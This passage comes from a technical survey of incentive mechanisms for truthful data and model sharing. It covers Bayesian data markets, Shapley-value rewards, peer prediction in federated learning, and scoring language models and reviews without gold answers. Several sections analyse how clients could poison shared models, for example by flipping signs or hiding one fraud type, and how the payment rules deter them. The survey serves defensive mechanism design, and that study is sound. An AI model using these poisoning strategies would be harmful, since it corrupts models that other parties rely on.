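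Duplicating data doesn't help under this rule. Suppose a passenger reports one bad flight as three separate flights. The center becomes almost certain that the airline is in trouble and raises its forecast of another bad flight from 0.3 to 0.496. The passenger still believes the probability is 0.3, and so expects a payment of 0.074 instead of the 0.154 that a single honest report would earn. But a dataset that leads to the same posterior as the true one earns the same payment. A hospital could submit invented records with the right averages, which would be harmless for this model but not for a center that wants to use the records for something else.

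The main drawback is that everyone must accept the center's prior and its statistical model. This extends the common-prior assumption of 2004 to all the parameters of a model. The computation can also be difficult. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* that the 2020 mechanism requires data that have a finite number of possible values or come from a particular family of distributions.

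Chen and colleagues judge methods of selecting and cleaning training data by the mutual information between the selected data and the test data. They estimate it by training Bayesian models on compressed versions of both. If a method only discards information about the true model, the mutual information cannot rise, by the data processing inequality. The usual test is instead to train a model on the selected data and measure its score on a benchmark. This encourages people to choose data that resemble the benchmark.

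In experiments with images and language preference data, benchmark scores could favour selections that looked more like the test data but contained less information. The new measure scored such selections lower. However, the theory is about the best model anyone could train from the data. It therefore treats removing duplicates as harmful or neutral, because this adds no information, even though it may well help when training an ordinary neural network.

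### Checking datasets against one another

Clinton and colleagues based their payments on the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard way of checking whether two samples come from the same distribution. For numerical data, the center scores an agent in four steps:

1. It picks one reading t at random from the other agents' data.
2. It calculates what share of their remaining readings is at or below t.
3. It makes the best possible forecast of that share from the agent's submitted data, using a known prior over distributions.
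4. It charges the agent the squared difference between the forecast and the actual share.

If t is 50, the forecast is 0.62, and the actual share is 0.60, the agent's loss is 0.0004. The best forecast under squared error is the expected value given the agent's true data, and the center computes it for the agent, so the agent does best to submit those data. This holds for every prior if the other agents are honest and everyone's data come from the same distribution. An honest agent with n readings has an expected loss of at most ¼(1/n + 1/m), where m is the number of other readings used in step 2. More real data reduce the expected loss unless they can't give the center any new information.

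This protects against padding a dataset with invented data. An agent with 100 readings could fit a curve to them and generate 900 more from it. The center would then treat all 1,000 as real and rely too heavily on whatever was unusual about the original 100. Most standard tests offer no such guarantee. Clinton and colleagues point out that the t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, among others, are not provably truthful when used as payments.

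For images and text, the center compares numerical features of the data and averages the losses. A second version of the mechanism needs no prior, but honesty is only an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as the datasets grow. In experiments with simulated, image and language data, agents who added fabricated samples from simple fitted models, diffusion models or language models had larger losses than honest agents.

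The assumption that everyone's data come from the same distribution is strong for organisations. A children's hospital that shares honest records with general hospitals would appear to have made them up, even though its data might be the most useful addition.

### Truthfulness and fair shares

Pointwise mutual information is symmetric, so when there are only two sources, each earns the same amount, even if one submits a thousand records and the other ten. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, regard this as unfair and combine truthful scores with a rule for dividing rewards.

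Their center holds a validation set T that the sources haven't seen. The value of a group C of sources is the amount by which the group's pooled data improve the prediction of T:

$$v(C)=\ln p(T\mid D_C)-\ln p(T)$$

Each source then receives its *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory that averages how much the source adds to the group's value over all possible orders of arrival. The last row of the table for the two hospitals shows this average influence. Sources that contribute equally to every group earn the same, and a source whose data repeat what others have earns less.

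Honesty is still an equilibrium after the division. Each term of the average is v(C with the source) − v(C without it), and the source's submission affects only the first part. That part is a logarithmic score, so if the other sources are honest, its expected value is highest when this source is honest too. The same is therefore true of the average. The Shapley values add up to the value of all the data together, and this total is highest in expectation when everyone is honest, so no other equilibrium pays the sources more in total.

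A fair reward depends on the other sources' data, so it can make honesty an equilibrium but not the best choice whatever the others do. Scoring each source alone would give that stronger guarantee, but it would overpay for redundant data. In one example, a source with 250 data points that another source already had was worth 0.135 alone, while a source with 300 points that nobody else had was worth 0.131. Their Shapley values reversed the order, at 0.042 and 0.049.

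Sim and colleagues tested the rule with four Bayesian models, mostly with three sources. One source either told the truth or tried one of five manipulations:

- withholding half of its data
- submitting three copies of everything
- adding noise to the labels
- adding noise to the inputs
- inserting mislabelled synthetic data

Submitting true data consistently earned the most when the center's model was roughly right. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the validation set without adjusting the model to account for it, withholding data or adding noise could earn more, because both made the model's predictions less confident. Capping rewards also weakened the incentive to submit true data. In one case, submitting three copies of the data reached the cap and earned as much as submitting the true data.

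If the center has no validation set, it can hold out part of each source's data and use it to score the other sources. It must not score a source on that source's own held-out data, because the source could then submit data that predict each other well. This restriction keeps honesty an equilibrium, but two sources that contribute equally may no longer earn exactly the same. The rule also assumes that a source cannot pose as two, which is reasonable for hospitals but not for anonymous workers.

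Shapley values require extra computation because the center must evaluate every possible group of sources, or a sample of groups if there are many. This may not be worthwhile for every purpose. When Richardson compared the average scores of accurate and corrupted data, Shapley values and ordinary influence gave almost identical results. These averages matter for filtering out bad data, but Sim and colleagues are concerned with what each source receives.

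### Personal measurements and preferences

Some training data describe the agents themselves. One person's weight is a poor guide to a stranger's, but a better guide to the weight of someone with the same height and waist size. The *personalised peer truth serum* of Goel and Faltings (2020) uses such correlations between several measurements from each person. It builds on a logarithmic version of PTS, which pays the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency among similar agents and its frequency among all agents. If 30% of people with similar measurements weigh between 80 and 85 kilograms, compared with 10% of everyone, reporting a weight in that range earns ln 3, or about 1.1.

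According to Richardson, the main assumption is that agents have hidden attributes that form normally distributed clusters. The center can use such correlations to detect a single implausible number, but it cannot detect someone who invents a whole person with a plausible combination of measurements, because honest people would produce the same distribution of reports.

Preferences are another special case. Developers of chatbots ask people which of two answers they prefer and use the choices to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. Each pair of answers is a new question, so the center may have only one comparison of any given pair. *Carrot and Stick*, a 2024 paper by Chen, Feng and Yu, solves this by using a third answer. If an annotator prefers A to B, the center looks up how one peer compared A with C and how another compared B with C. It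 pays

$$\mathbf 1[A\text{ beats }C]-\mathbf 1[B\text{ beats }C]$$

and the negative of this if the annotator prefers B. Honesty pays if anyone who prefers A to B also believes that A is more likely than B to beat C in the eyes of others. If an annotator puts these probabilities at 0.7 and 0.5, honesty earns 0.2 on average and lying earns −0.2. An annotator who likes A but knows that most people prefer B has a reason to lie, much like the player who recognised the lynx.

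Signals that take little effort to observe are a problem here too. Suppose all annotators choose the longer answer. If A is longer than B and the length of C is random, C's length falls between the other two one time in three. The payment is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so choosing by length earns 1/3 on average without anyone reading the answers. Annotators who judge quality can earn that much only if they agree perfectly on how good each answer is.

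## Paying for model updates in federated learning, 2020–2026

In each round of federated learning, the center sends out the current model, every client trains it further on its own data, and the center adds the average of their updates to the model. In the standard method, federated averaging, clients with more data have more weight in the average. The center has to trust clients to report truthfully how much data they have and whether they did any training.

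Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning*, simulated the damage such clients can do, using click data from the shopping site Taobao. When a quarter of the clients sent random numbers instead of training, the model's predictions got substantially worse. Adding a lot of noise to honest updates, which clients may do to protect privacy, had a similar effect.

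### What a fair share costs to compute

Influence measured against everyone else's data undervalues clients whose data overlap. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, give an example with three clients, here called A, B and C, whose model learns to recognise handwritten digits:

| Data used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
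| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.75 |
| C | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.90 |
| B and C | 0.95 |
| All three | 0.98 |

Removing A, B or C from the full group lowers accuracy by 0.03, 0.08 or 0.13. These losses add up to 0.24, although the three clients together raised accuracy by 0.88. The Shapley value from the previous section divides up the whole gain. For n clients, who can join in n! different orders, the formula is:

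$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(S_\pi\cup\{i\})-v(S_\pi)\right]$$

Here v is the accuracy that a group's data produce, and S_π is the group that joined before client i in the order π. Client A adds 0.60 if it joins first, 0.10 if it joins second and 0.03 if it joins last, so its Shapley value is 0.243. B's is 0.293 and C's is 0.343, and the three add up to 0.88.

Ten clients form 1,024 groups that the center must evaluate, and twenty form more than a million. (Witt and colleagues say ten clients require 3.6 million retrainings, but that is the number of possible orderings of the clients, and many orderings use the same groups.) Besides sampling, the center can save work by building a group's model from updates it already has instead of retraining it. The center still needs a test set that represents the data the model will be used on. Such a set may not exist, and clients who don't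 trust the center may not trust its choice either.

### Images and parameters as tasks

Peer prediction needs no correct labels, but it does need many similar tasks. There are two ways to find them in federated learning:

| In peer prediction | Scoring predictions | Scoring updates |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One image from a shared collection | One parameter of the model |
| Unknown truth | The image's correct label | The direction in which the parameter should move |
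| Signal | The trained model's label for the image | The direction in which the client's training moved the parameter |
| Report | The label the client sends | The direction or rounded value the client sends |

In both cases, effort means training the model on the client's own data. A client that makes no effort might send random labels, an update of all zeros or random numbers.

Scoring predictions requires a shared set of images, which need not be labeled, while scoring updates requires only what clients already send. Both methods require the center to see each client's report separately, so neither works if encryption lets it see only the sum of the clients' reports.

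### Scoring a classifier's predictions

*Incentives for Federated Learning* (Liu and Wei, 2020) treats each client's classifier as an agent that observes a label for every shared image. The center scores the classifier against the correct labels if it knows them, and against another client's classifier if it doesn't. Both scores use correlated agreement, which rewards pairs of labels that occur together more often than they would by chance.

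With two labels, the center needs to know very little to run this rule. Let eᵢ be the sum of a classifier's two error rates, so a classifier that misses 20% of malignant scans and raises a false alarm for 20% of benign ones has eᵢ = 0.4. If a share h of the scans is malignant and the two clients' errors are independent given the truth, each diagonal entry of the delta matrix is

$$h(1-h)(1-e_i)(1-e_j)$$

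The two diagonal entries together give the payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for agents whose two error rates can differ. If both classifiers are better than chance, the diagonal entries are positive and the others are negative, so the center can reward exact matches and subtract matches on different images.

The payment depends on the sum of the error rates, not on overall accuracy. If 5% of scans are malignant, a classifier that labels every scan "benign" is 95% accurate but earns nothing. Liu and Wei prove that when the two labels are equally common, a more accurate classifier earns more. They leave the general case open.

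Liu and Wei tested the scores with two classifiers on each of two standard image collections. The classifiers were 99.4% and 99.7% accurate on handwritten digits, and 62% and 77% accurate on photographs of objects. They then replaced up to half of a classifier's labels with false ones. In most cases, the score fell steadily as the share of false labels rose, even when the only reference was the other classifier. The score became erratic in some tests on the photographs, especially when an attack had also corrupted the reference labels.

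All of these tests started with a trained classifier, so they don't resolve the objection by Richardson and colleagues that a client could use the center's current model as a low-effort signal.

### Comparing uploaded parameters

Lv and colleagues wanted a method that needs no shared images, so they applied correlated agreement to the updates themselves. They also wanted to allow for clients with different data, and therefore estimated a separate delta matrix for each pair of clients. Their *pairwise correlated agreement* works as follows:

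1. The center rounds each parameter's update to one of h levels.
2. It compares each client with a few randomly chosen peers (five in the experiments).
3. For each pair, it splits the parameters into two halves and estimates a delta matrix from each half.
4. It scores the parameters in one half with the matrix from the other, so that no parameter affects the rule that scores it.
5. The client's score is the average over its peers and over a sample of bonus parameters, after subtracting the score on penalty parameters.

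The center can pay clients according to this score Q, or use Q to set their weight in the average instead of relying on how much data they claim to have. Lv and colleagues make the weight proportional to exp(αQ). With α = 10, a client that scores 0.18 counts about six times as much as one that scores 0.

In a test with handwritten digits, 100 clients had 600 images each, mostly of only two digits, and 20 clients took part in each round. When up to 20% of the clients sent random numbers, the new method gave them a weight close to zero, compared with 0.05 under federated averaging. When all clients were honest, the final model was 94.2% accurate with the new weights and 94.6% accurate with federated averaging. On the Taobao data, where the amount of data may be a poorer guide to its value, the new weights gave better predictions than federated averaging even without cheating.

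However, random numbers are the easiest kind of cheating to detect. As in the file-number problem, a client can tell the tasks apart without doing the work, because it knows where each parameter sits in the network. If updates are usually large in some layers and small in others, a client that hasn't trained could send values that follow this pattern. It would still match its peers more often on the same parameter than on different ones.

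Lv and colleagues assume that the updates to all parameters are independent and follow the same distribution. As evidence, they report two statistical tests on randomly chosen parameters that found no significant violation (p = 0.185 and 0.343), but this is weak support for an assumption about a whole network.

### Voting on labels for public data

In *federated distillation*, clients share labels instead of model parameters. Each client trains its own model and uses it to label a public collection of images. The clients then take a majority vote on each image and train their models further on the winning labels. They can use different kinds of models, and they send far less data than if they shared the parameters of a large network.

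Witt, Zafar and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Based 1-bit Compressed Federated Distillation on Blockchain*, pay for these votes with a version of the peer truth serum for crowdsourcing (PTSC). If client i gives image j the label x, it receives

$$\tau_{ij}=\lambda\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\frac{\mathbf 1[x_{pj}=x]}{R_i[x]}-\beta\right)$$

where P is the number of peers who labelled the image, Rᵢ[x] is the share of label x among all the other clients' votes, λ sets the level of pay, and β is a charge for each vote. With β = 1, this is the ordinary PTSC payment. If ten digits are equally common and λ = 1, a client that matches its peers on 90% of images averages 9 − β, and one that guesses averages 1 − β.

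A higher charge discourages clients from voting on images they are unsure about. With β = 5, a vote on one of the ten digits pays only if the client expects to match at least half of its peers, even before accounting for the cost of training.

A *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain, takes the place of the center:

1. The clients agree on the images, the possible labels, λ and β, and each pays a deposit.
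2. Each client trains its model, labels the images and counts how often it used each label.
3. It sends the contract a cryptographic hash of its labels, its counts and a random number. The hash commits the client to its labels without revealing them, so others can't copy them.
4. Once the commitments are in, each client reveals its labels. The contract checks them against the hash, and a client that doesn't reveal its labels loses its deposit.
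5. The contract adds up the label counts and subtracts each client's own to find Rᵢ.
6. For each image, it pays clients by the formula above and records the label with the most votes.
7. The clients download the winning labels and train on them.

The published formula for Rᵢ has a small error. It divides the other clients' counts by the number of votes from all n clients instead of the number from the other n − 1. With ten clients, the shares add up to 0.9 instead of 1, so guessing earns about 1.11 − β and is slightly profitable at β = 1.

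A more basic problem is that the label with the highest expected reward may not be the one to which the client gives the highest probability. Witt and colleagues give an example in which 90% of images belong to class a and 10% to class b, and a client gives one image a probability of 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b. Before the charge, the expected reward is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for voting for a and 0.2/0.1 = 2 for voting for b. The client therefore votes for b, although its probability for a is four times as high. Exact matching with a penalty for chance has the same flaw, since the expected payments are −0.1 for a and 0.1 for b.

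The proofs for these rules assume that the label is the agent's only signal. But a classifier usually also outputs probabilities, which a client can use to choose a label that pays more than the most probable one. If all classes are equally common, the most probable label pays the most.

Witt and colleagues tested the rule in a single round with ten simulated clients and up to 40,000 public images of digits. Clients with more data or better-trained models earned more. Honest clients earned more than those who guessed, and more than a group that reported every digit below 5 as 0 and every other digit as 9. The researchers considered the contract too expensive to run on the public blockchains of the time, because every node in the network must repeat the computation.

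### Counting matching labels and signs

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement* (KFCA), by Witt and colleagues (2026), returns to scoring with a bonus and a penalty but drops the delta matrix. It uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 rule, which gives a bonus when reports match on the same task and subtracts a penalty when they match on different tasks. The center averages the payment over many tasks and several peers. In the version for predictions, the reports are labels for public images. In the version for updates, they are plus or minus signs showing whether training raised or lowered each parameter.

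Shnayder and colleagues had already studied this rule for more than two labels, and Liu and Wei had derived it for classifiers. KFCA's main contribution is therefore to apply the rule to the signs of model updates and test it in that setting.

Honesty is rewarded under what Witt and colleagues call the *categorical-world condition*, in which every diagonal entry of the delta matrix is positive and every other entry is negative. Shnayder and colleagues had already shown that exact matching is strongly truthful in this case.

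With two labels or signs, the condition holds if each client is right more than half the time and errors are independent given the truth. With more than two labels, informative and independent reports do not guarantee the condition, although Witt and colleagues argue that they do. Suppose that ten digits are equally common, and that each model mistakes a 4 for a 9, or a 9 for a 4, 20% of the time and makes no other errors. When one model reports 4, a peer reports 9 with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, compared with 0.10 by chance. Honest clients then earn 0.836 on average, while clients that report 4 for both digits earn 0.880. In this example, the condition fails once the confusion rate exceeds about 5%.

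Dropping the matrix makes the rule faster. With 1,000 clients, a center that estimates the matrix from every pair makes 499,500 comparisons, while one that compares each client with five peers makes 5,000. But Lv and colleagues had already avoided comparing every pair by limiting each client to five peers. KFCA also lets the center pay a client before all the others have reported.

To see whether the payments were fair, Witt and colleagues compared them with exact Shapley values for ten clients who trained a small network on handwritten digits. They tested five settings, in which clients had either similar data, different digits, different amounts of data, false labels or noisy images. On average, KFCA's payments were closer to the Shapley values than correlated agreement's payments were, and took far less time to compute. The comparison doesn't include an equal split. Where clients contribute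 similar amounts, an equal split would also be close to the Shapley values, so it is hard to tell how well KFCA distinguishes good clients from mediocre ones.

### Whether correlated agreement pays label-flippers

Witt and colleagues' main argument for KFCA is that correlated agreement pays clients in full for flipping their labels. They support this claim in two ways. One is an equation in the main text, which shows that two clients who both flip earn as much as two honest ones. No rule can prevent that without outside knowledge, and KFCA also pays the two flipping clients in full.

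In the appendix, only one client flips its labels. The first client reports 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the second reports 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Witt and colleagues compute the delta matrix from these same reports, so different labels count as a match and both clients earn the maximum of 0.5.

The result depends on where the matrix comes from. In the two-label scan example, a lone flipper gives the same label as an honest peer 32% of the time:

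| Source of the delta matrix | What counts as a match | Payment to the flipper |
|---|---|---|
| The flipper's and the peer's own reports | Different labels | 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 |
| An honest majority's reports | The same label | 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18 |

The pairwise method of Lv and colleagues therefore has this flaw, since it estimates the matrix from the two clients it is scoring. Witt and colleagues used this kind of method in their experiment, and a client that flipped its signs damaged the model but still received its full reward. A center that used the same scores as weights would also give the harmful update full weight.

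Correlated agreement can instead use a single matrix that the center estimates from all pairs of clients. If one of five clients flips, six of the ten pairs are honest and four include the flipper, so clients agree 53.6% of the time on average. This is more than chance, so the matrix has the right signs and the flipper earns −0.18. With two labels, correlated agreement and KFCA are then the same rule.

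KFCA relies on an honest majority. Witt and colleagues claim that any majority is enough with two labels, but their proof assumes that attackers' models are as noisy as honest clients' models. Liu and Wei had found a stricter limit that depends on the attackers' accuracy. If honest clients are right 80% of the time and attackers know and flip every true label, an honest client earns 0.18 against an honest peer and −0.30 against an attacker. Honest reporting then loses money once attackers make up more than 37.5% of the clients.

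### Tests with language models and circuit boards

Witt and colleagues also tested KFCA on *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that clients train while the rest of a language model stays fixed. They used the set-ups that performed best on a public leaderboard for federated training in January 2026. These covered general language, finance, medicine and programming, and used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each set-up had 10 or 20 clients, two of which took part in each of ten rounds.

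In all four fields and every round, the signs of the updates met the categorical-world condition. The payments for different kinds of behaviour against an honest peer were:

| Update sent | Payment |
|---|---|
| Honest | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| All zeros or random numbers | About 0 |
| Every sign flipped | −0.37 to −0.46 |
| The client's own update from two to five rounds earlier | Less than honest, and lower the older the update |
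| 75% honest, the rest random | About half of the honest payment |
| 50% honest, the rest random | About a quarter of the honest payment |
| 25% honest, the rest random | Close to 0 |

Honest clients earned the most in every case, but two of the results don't fit the payment rule. A client that flips every sign should earn exactly the negative of the honest payment, so the payments in the first and third rows should differ only in sign. A client whose update is 75% honest should earn 75% of the full payment, not half. The reported figures are close to what clients would earn if the peer had also randomised the same share of its signs.

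The other test used 672 images from a circuit-board production line, where cameras check whether workers have fitted each component. Five simulated clients trained a small network to recognise missing components. KFCA paid the one client with poor data less than the other four, who received similar amounts. The rule can therefore run on factory data, but a test with one poor client provides little evidence of how reliably it identifies such clients.

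In both tests, the researchers computed rewards for behaviour they had chosen themselves, so the tests don't show how real firms would respond to the payments.

Witt and colleagues also sketched a blockchain version. Clients put only a hash of their reports on the blockchain and store the reports themselves elsewhere. A public source of randomness picks a pair of clients and the tasks to compare, the two clients reveal their reports, and a smart contract scores and pays them. Witt and colleagues have written a prototype of the contract but not the rest of the system. They leave open who would combine the updates without becoming a new central authority, and how to stop one party from posing as several clients.

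### Clients with different data

In the adapter tests, every client had a random, equal share of the data, but hospitals' data differ much more than that. When Witt and colleagues divided images of digits very unevenly among five clients, the condition still held for every pair, but honest clients earned only 0.039 and flippers −0.039, so two honest clients' signs matched only slightly more often than they would by chance. In a similar test with news articles, they report that the condition held for every pair only when the division was less uneven.

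If two clients have no classes in common, one model may always predict "cat" and the other always "dog", and both clients earn nothing. Witt and colleagues regard this as a limit of all peer prediction, since neither client can check the other.

A client whose data are unusual but valuable is a harder case, because the mapping assumes that each parameter has one right direction for all clients. If four hospitals treat adults and one treats children, the children's hospital may honestly move many parameters in the opposite direction from the others. The rule then pays it like a client that flips some of its signs. If the center also weights updates by these scores, it reduces the influence of the only client with data on children.

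### A common starting model

All clients begin each round with the same model. Witt and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes honest updates point in similar directions. They also argue that errors are independent once the starting model is fixed, since clients don't communicate while they train. But clients can make the same mistakes without communicating. If the starting model associates snow with wolves, for example, several clients may keep labelling huskies in the snow as wolves, and the rule pays them for agreeing.

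The starting model also makes free-riding easier. A client that has kept the previous round's model can subtract it from the new one and send the difference as its update. The adapter tests included a client that reuses its own old updates, but not one that uses this strategy. If all clients sent this difference, the signs of their updates would always match. With equal numbers of plus and minus signs, each client would earn 0.50, more than the 0.21 to 0.45 that honest clients earned.

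The center might be able to prevent this, because it knows what it sent out. Zhang and colleagues' method for handling annotators who copy a language model compares only tasks to which the model gives the same label. Similarly, the center could draw penalty parameters only from those that moved in the same direction as the bonus parameter in the previous round. A client that repeated the last update would then match its peers equally often on bonus and penalty parameters, and would earn nothing. None of the four federated learning papers tries this.

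### Clients that gain from harming others

The theorems assume that clients care only about their payment and how much effort they put in. Two banks that train a fraud detector together may also compete, so each may gain if the other's detector is worse. A bank could send a harmful update and correct for it in its own copy of the model.

In the two-label example, flipping every label lowers a client's payment per task from 0.18 to −0.18, a loss of 0.36. If a bank would gain $1,000 from spoiling the model, the center must multiply the payments by more than 2,778 to deter it. Each honest client then earns about $500, and a client that flips every label owes about $500, so the center would need to collect deposits.

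A subtler attack is much harder to deter. If the bank flips only 1% of its labels, chosen to hide one kind of fraud, its payment falls by only 2%. For the bank to lose $1,000 this way, the center would have to pay each honest client about $50,000.

Dividing a fixed sum among clients can weaken the incentive further. In the 2021 design by Witt and colleagues, the clients' own deposits fund the rewards, so a client makes money only if its score is above average. Suppose a center divides deposits this way but scores clients by matching labels. If one of ten honest clients starts flipping its labels, its score falls by 0.36 and the others' average score falls by 0.04, so it loses 0.32 relative to them. With only two clients in a round, as in the adapter tests, both scores fall by the same amount, so the client that flips loses nothing.

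## Scoring and training language models by their peers, 2022–2026

A center that has labels from several classifiers usually takes a majority vote. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that errors tend to cancel out in such a vote if the classifiers are better than chance and their errors are uncorrelated. If three classifiers are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time. Correlated errors can make the majority worse than the average classifier. Suppose 30% of scans are difficult. If exactly two of the three classifiers mislabel each difficult scan and none mislabels the rest, the classifiers are wrong 20% of the time on average, but the majority is wrong 30% of the time.

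The Bayesian truth serum suggests choosing the answer that is more common than expected. Suppose a third of the scans with a faint shadow are malignant, and 40% of classifiers label a malignant scan correctly while 10% label a benign scan malignant. A majority vote then misses every tumour. But "malignant" gets 20% of the votes on average, so a 40% vote for it points to a tumour and a 10% vote points to a benign scan.

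*Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) applied this idea to classification. A center can ask people how they expect others to answer, but an ordinary classifier makes no such prediction. Luo and Liu therefore developed two methods that use machine learning to detect when an answer is surprisingly common. On real datasets, these methods were more accurate than majority voting and other popular ways to combine classifiers. They use the serum only to combine answers, not to reward honesty, because the classifiers receive no payment and do not act strategically.

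### Scoring written reviews

Labels can match exactly, but two people who review the same paper almost never write the same sentences. The center also can't count how often each pair of reviews occurs, because it will rarely see the same review twice. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, solve this problem with a language model, which predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The center puts the agent's review x into the model's prompt and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the successive tokens of the peer's review y:

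$$\ln \Pr[y\mid x]=\sum_k \ln \Pr[y_k\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}]$$

This is the payment rule of Miller and colleagues, except that the language model supplies the beliefs that the center would otherwise have to know. If a reviewer points out a gap in a proof, the model assigns a higher probability to another review that mentions the proof, and the first reviewer earns more if the other review does mention it.

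The theory assumes that the model's forecast of the peer's review, given an honest review, is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the true distribution. If the peer is careful and honest, a reviewer can gain at most ε on average by lying or reading less carefully. This bound holds even for text written to manipulate the model, because no forecast based on what the reviewer knows can score higher on average than the true distribution, and an honest review scores within ε of that maximum on average.

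Lu and colleagues call this assumption strong, and ε could be large in practice. Suppose careful reading takes effort worth $30 more than skimming and adds 3 nats of information about the peer's review. The center must then pay at least $10 per nat. If ε is also 3 nats, the guarantee allows a gain of $30 from skimming, as much as the payment was meant to cover. The divergence adds up over the text, so an average error of 0.01 nats per token reaches 3 nats in a 300-token review.

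A review can also predict another for superficial reasons, such as similar phrasing or a summary of the same abstract. Lu and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite all reviews in a standard form before scoring. In a second version of the rule, they also put the paper's abstract into the prompt, so that a review that only repeats the abstract adds nothing to the forecast.

They tested the rules on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020, when few reviewers could have used a language model. They also used 198,444 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. For models that don't reveal token probabilities, they asked GPT-4 to rate how strongly one review supports or contradicts each judgement in another, from −3 to 3.

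Average scores fell significantly when Lu and colleagues replaced a review with one written about a different item, or deleted every second sentence or judgement. For the conference papers, human reviews scored highest on average, followed by those from GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. Adding the abstract to the prompt increased the penalty for machine-written reviews.

The tests show differences between averages over 500 or 1,000 comparisons, so they don't show how fairly the rule would pay an individual reviewer. Nobody was paid, and the ranking rests on the assumption that human reviews were better. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their work would be largely unnecessary if models wrote better reviews than careful people.

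### Judging models without correct answers

The same scores can evaluate language models themselves. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) scores a model's judgement by its pointwise mutual information with a reference judgement, which need not be correct. The paper reports that computing the score with a smaller model doesn't significantly change the results.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) compares the rule of Lu and colleagues with two other estimates of mutual information. One uses token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal. The other needs only a model's judgment of whether two texts come from the same source, so a center can use it with any language model that answers questions. As with the bonus and penalty of the multi-task rules, the center takes the rate at which the model answers "same" for texts that belong together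 and subtracts the rate for texts that don't. The difference can never exceed the total variation distance between the two cases.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that scores labels instead of text. One model answers questions, and three others, the discriminators, label each answer correct or incorrect. Kong's determinant rule scores each discriminator by comparing its labels with the others'. After each round, a learning rule shifts the discriminators' probabilities towards the labels that scored higher, without changing the models' parameters. The majority label then serves as feedback for the answering model.

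All the models had about 7 billion parameters. The questions came from standard tests of school science (ARC), many academic subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Best discriminator before | Majority before | Majority after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4 | 84.2 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 70.7 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 50.8 | 70.7 |
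| GPQA | 17.4 | 9.2 | 22.5 |

Much of the improvement comes from weaker models catching up with the strongest one, but the final majority also beats the best single model on every test. The GPQA result is still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

The determinant rule does not fully explain these gains. It rewards agents for reporting their own judgement, so models that were honest from the start would have had no incentive to change their labels. Yet one discriminator's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 57% to 86%. Either its first labels weren't its best judgement, or the learning rule moved its labels towards those of its peers. The convergence proof also assumes that the models start close to honest reporting. It describes convergence to "the unique" equilibrium, but Waggoner and Chen proved that there must be uninformative equilibria elsewhere.

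Chen, Zhu and colleagues also assume that the discriminators' errors are independent given the truth, because the models run separately. But models that run separately can still share mistakes they learned in training. Two of the three discriminators belong to the Qwen family, and one of those two also wrote the answers.

### Source, target and expert

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) presents a method for evaluating and training models that are stronger than any trusted judge. A weak model that grades a strong model's answers directly may reward whatever sounds convincing, so the method uses the weak model only to predict what other models will answer.

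In slides for a talk, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle: how many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, though the obvious one is 3, the ratio of the radii. The setters of the 1982 SAT, an American university admissions test, got this question wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can often guess that others will say 3, while someone who believes it is 3 has little reason to expect others to say 4.

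A center could therefore ask models to predict one another's answers, and reward those that predict well and are hard to predict. But a model could make itself unpredictable by answering at random. Qiu and colleagues instead have the models only answer the question, and leave the predicting to a separate model. In each round, one participant is the *source*, another is the *target*, and the separate model is the *expert*. The source's score is the amount by which its answer helps the expert predict the target's answer:

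$$\ln \Pr[\text{target}\mid\text{source}]-\ln\Pr[\text{target}]$$

Each participant takes both roles, and its final score is its average score as a source. Each score is again the pointwise mutual information, computed from the expert's probabilities.

Suppose that the expert expects the target to answer 4 with probability 0.2 and 3 with probability 0.8. If the source argues for 4, the expert raises the probability of 4 to 0.6. If the source argues for 3, the expert lowers it to 0.1. The scores are:

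| | Target answers 4 | Target answers 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source argues for 4 | ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 | ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69 |
| Source argues for 3 | ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69 | ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.12 |

If a source has worked out that the answer is 4 and shares the expert's beliefs, its expected score is 0.38 for answering honestly and −0.37 for arguing for 3. If a source believes the answer is 3, its expected score is 0.04 for answering honestly and −0.51 for arguing for 4. The honest answer has the higher expected score in both cases, although one of the honest answers is wrong.

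The table is symmetric, so the source and target would receive the same score if they exchanged roles. Two participants who face only each other therefore tie on every question if the expert's probabilities are consistent. The theorems guarantee that an honest participant earns more than it would have by lying, but not that it earns more than a participant who lies, which is the comparison needed to rank models.

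### What the two theorems assume

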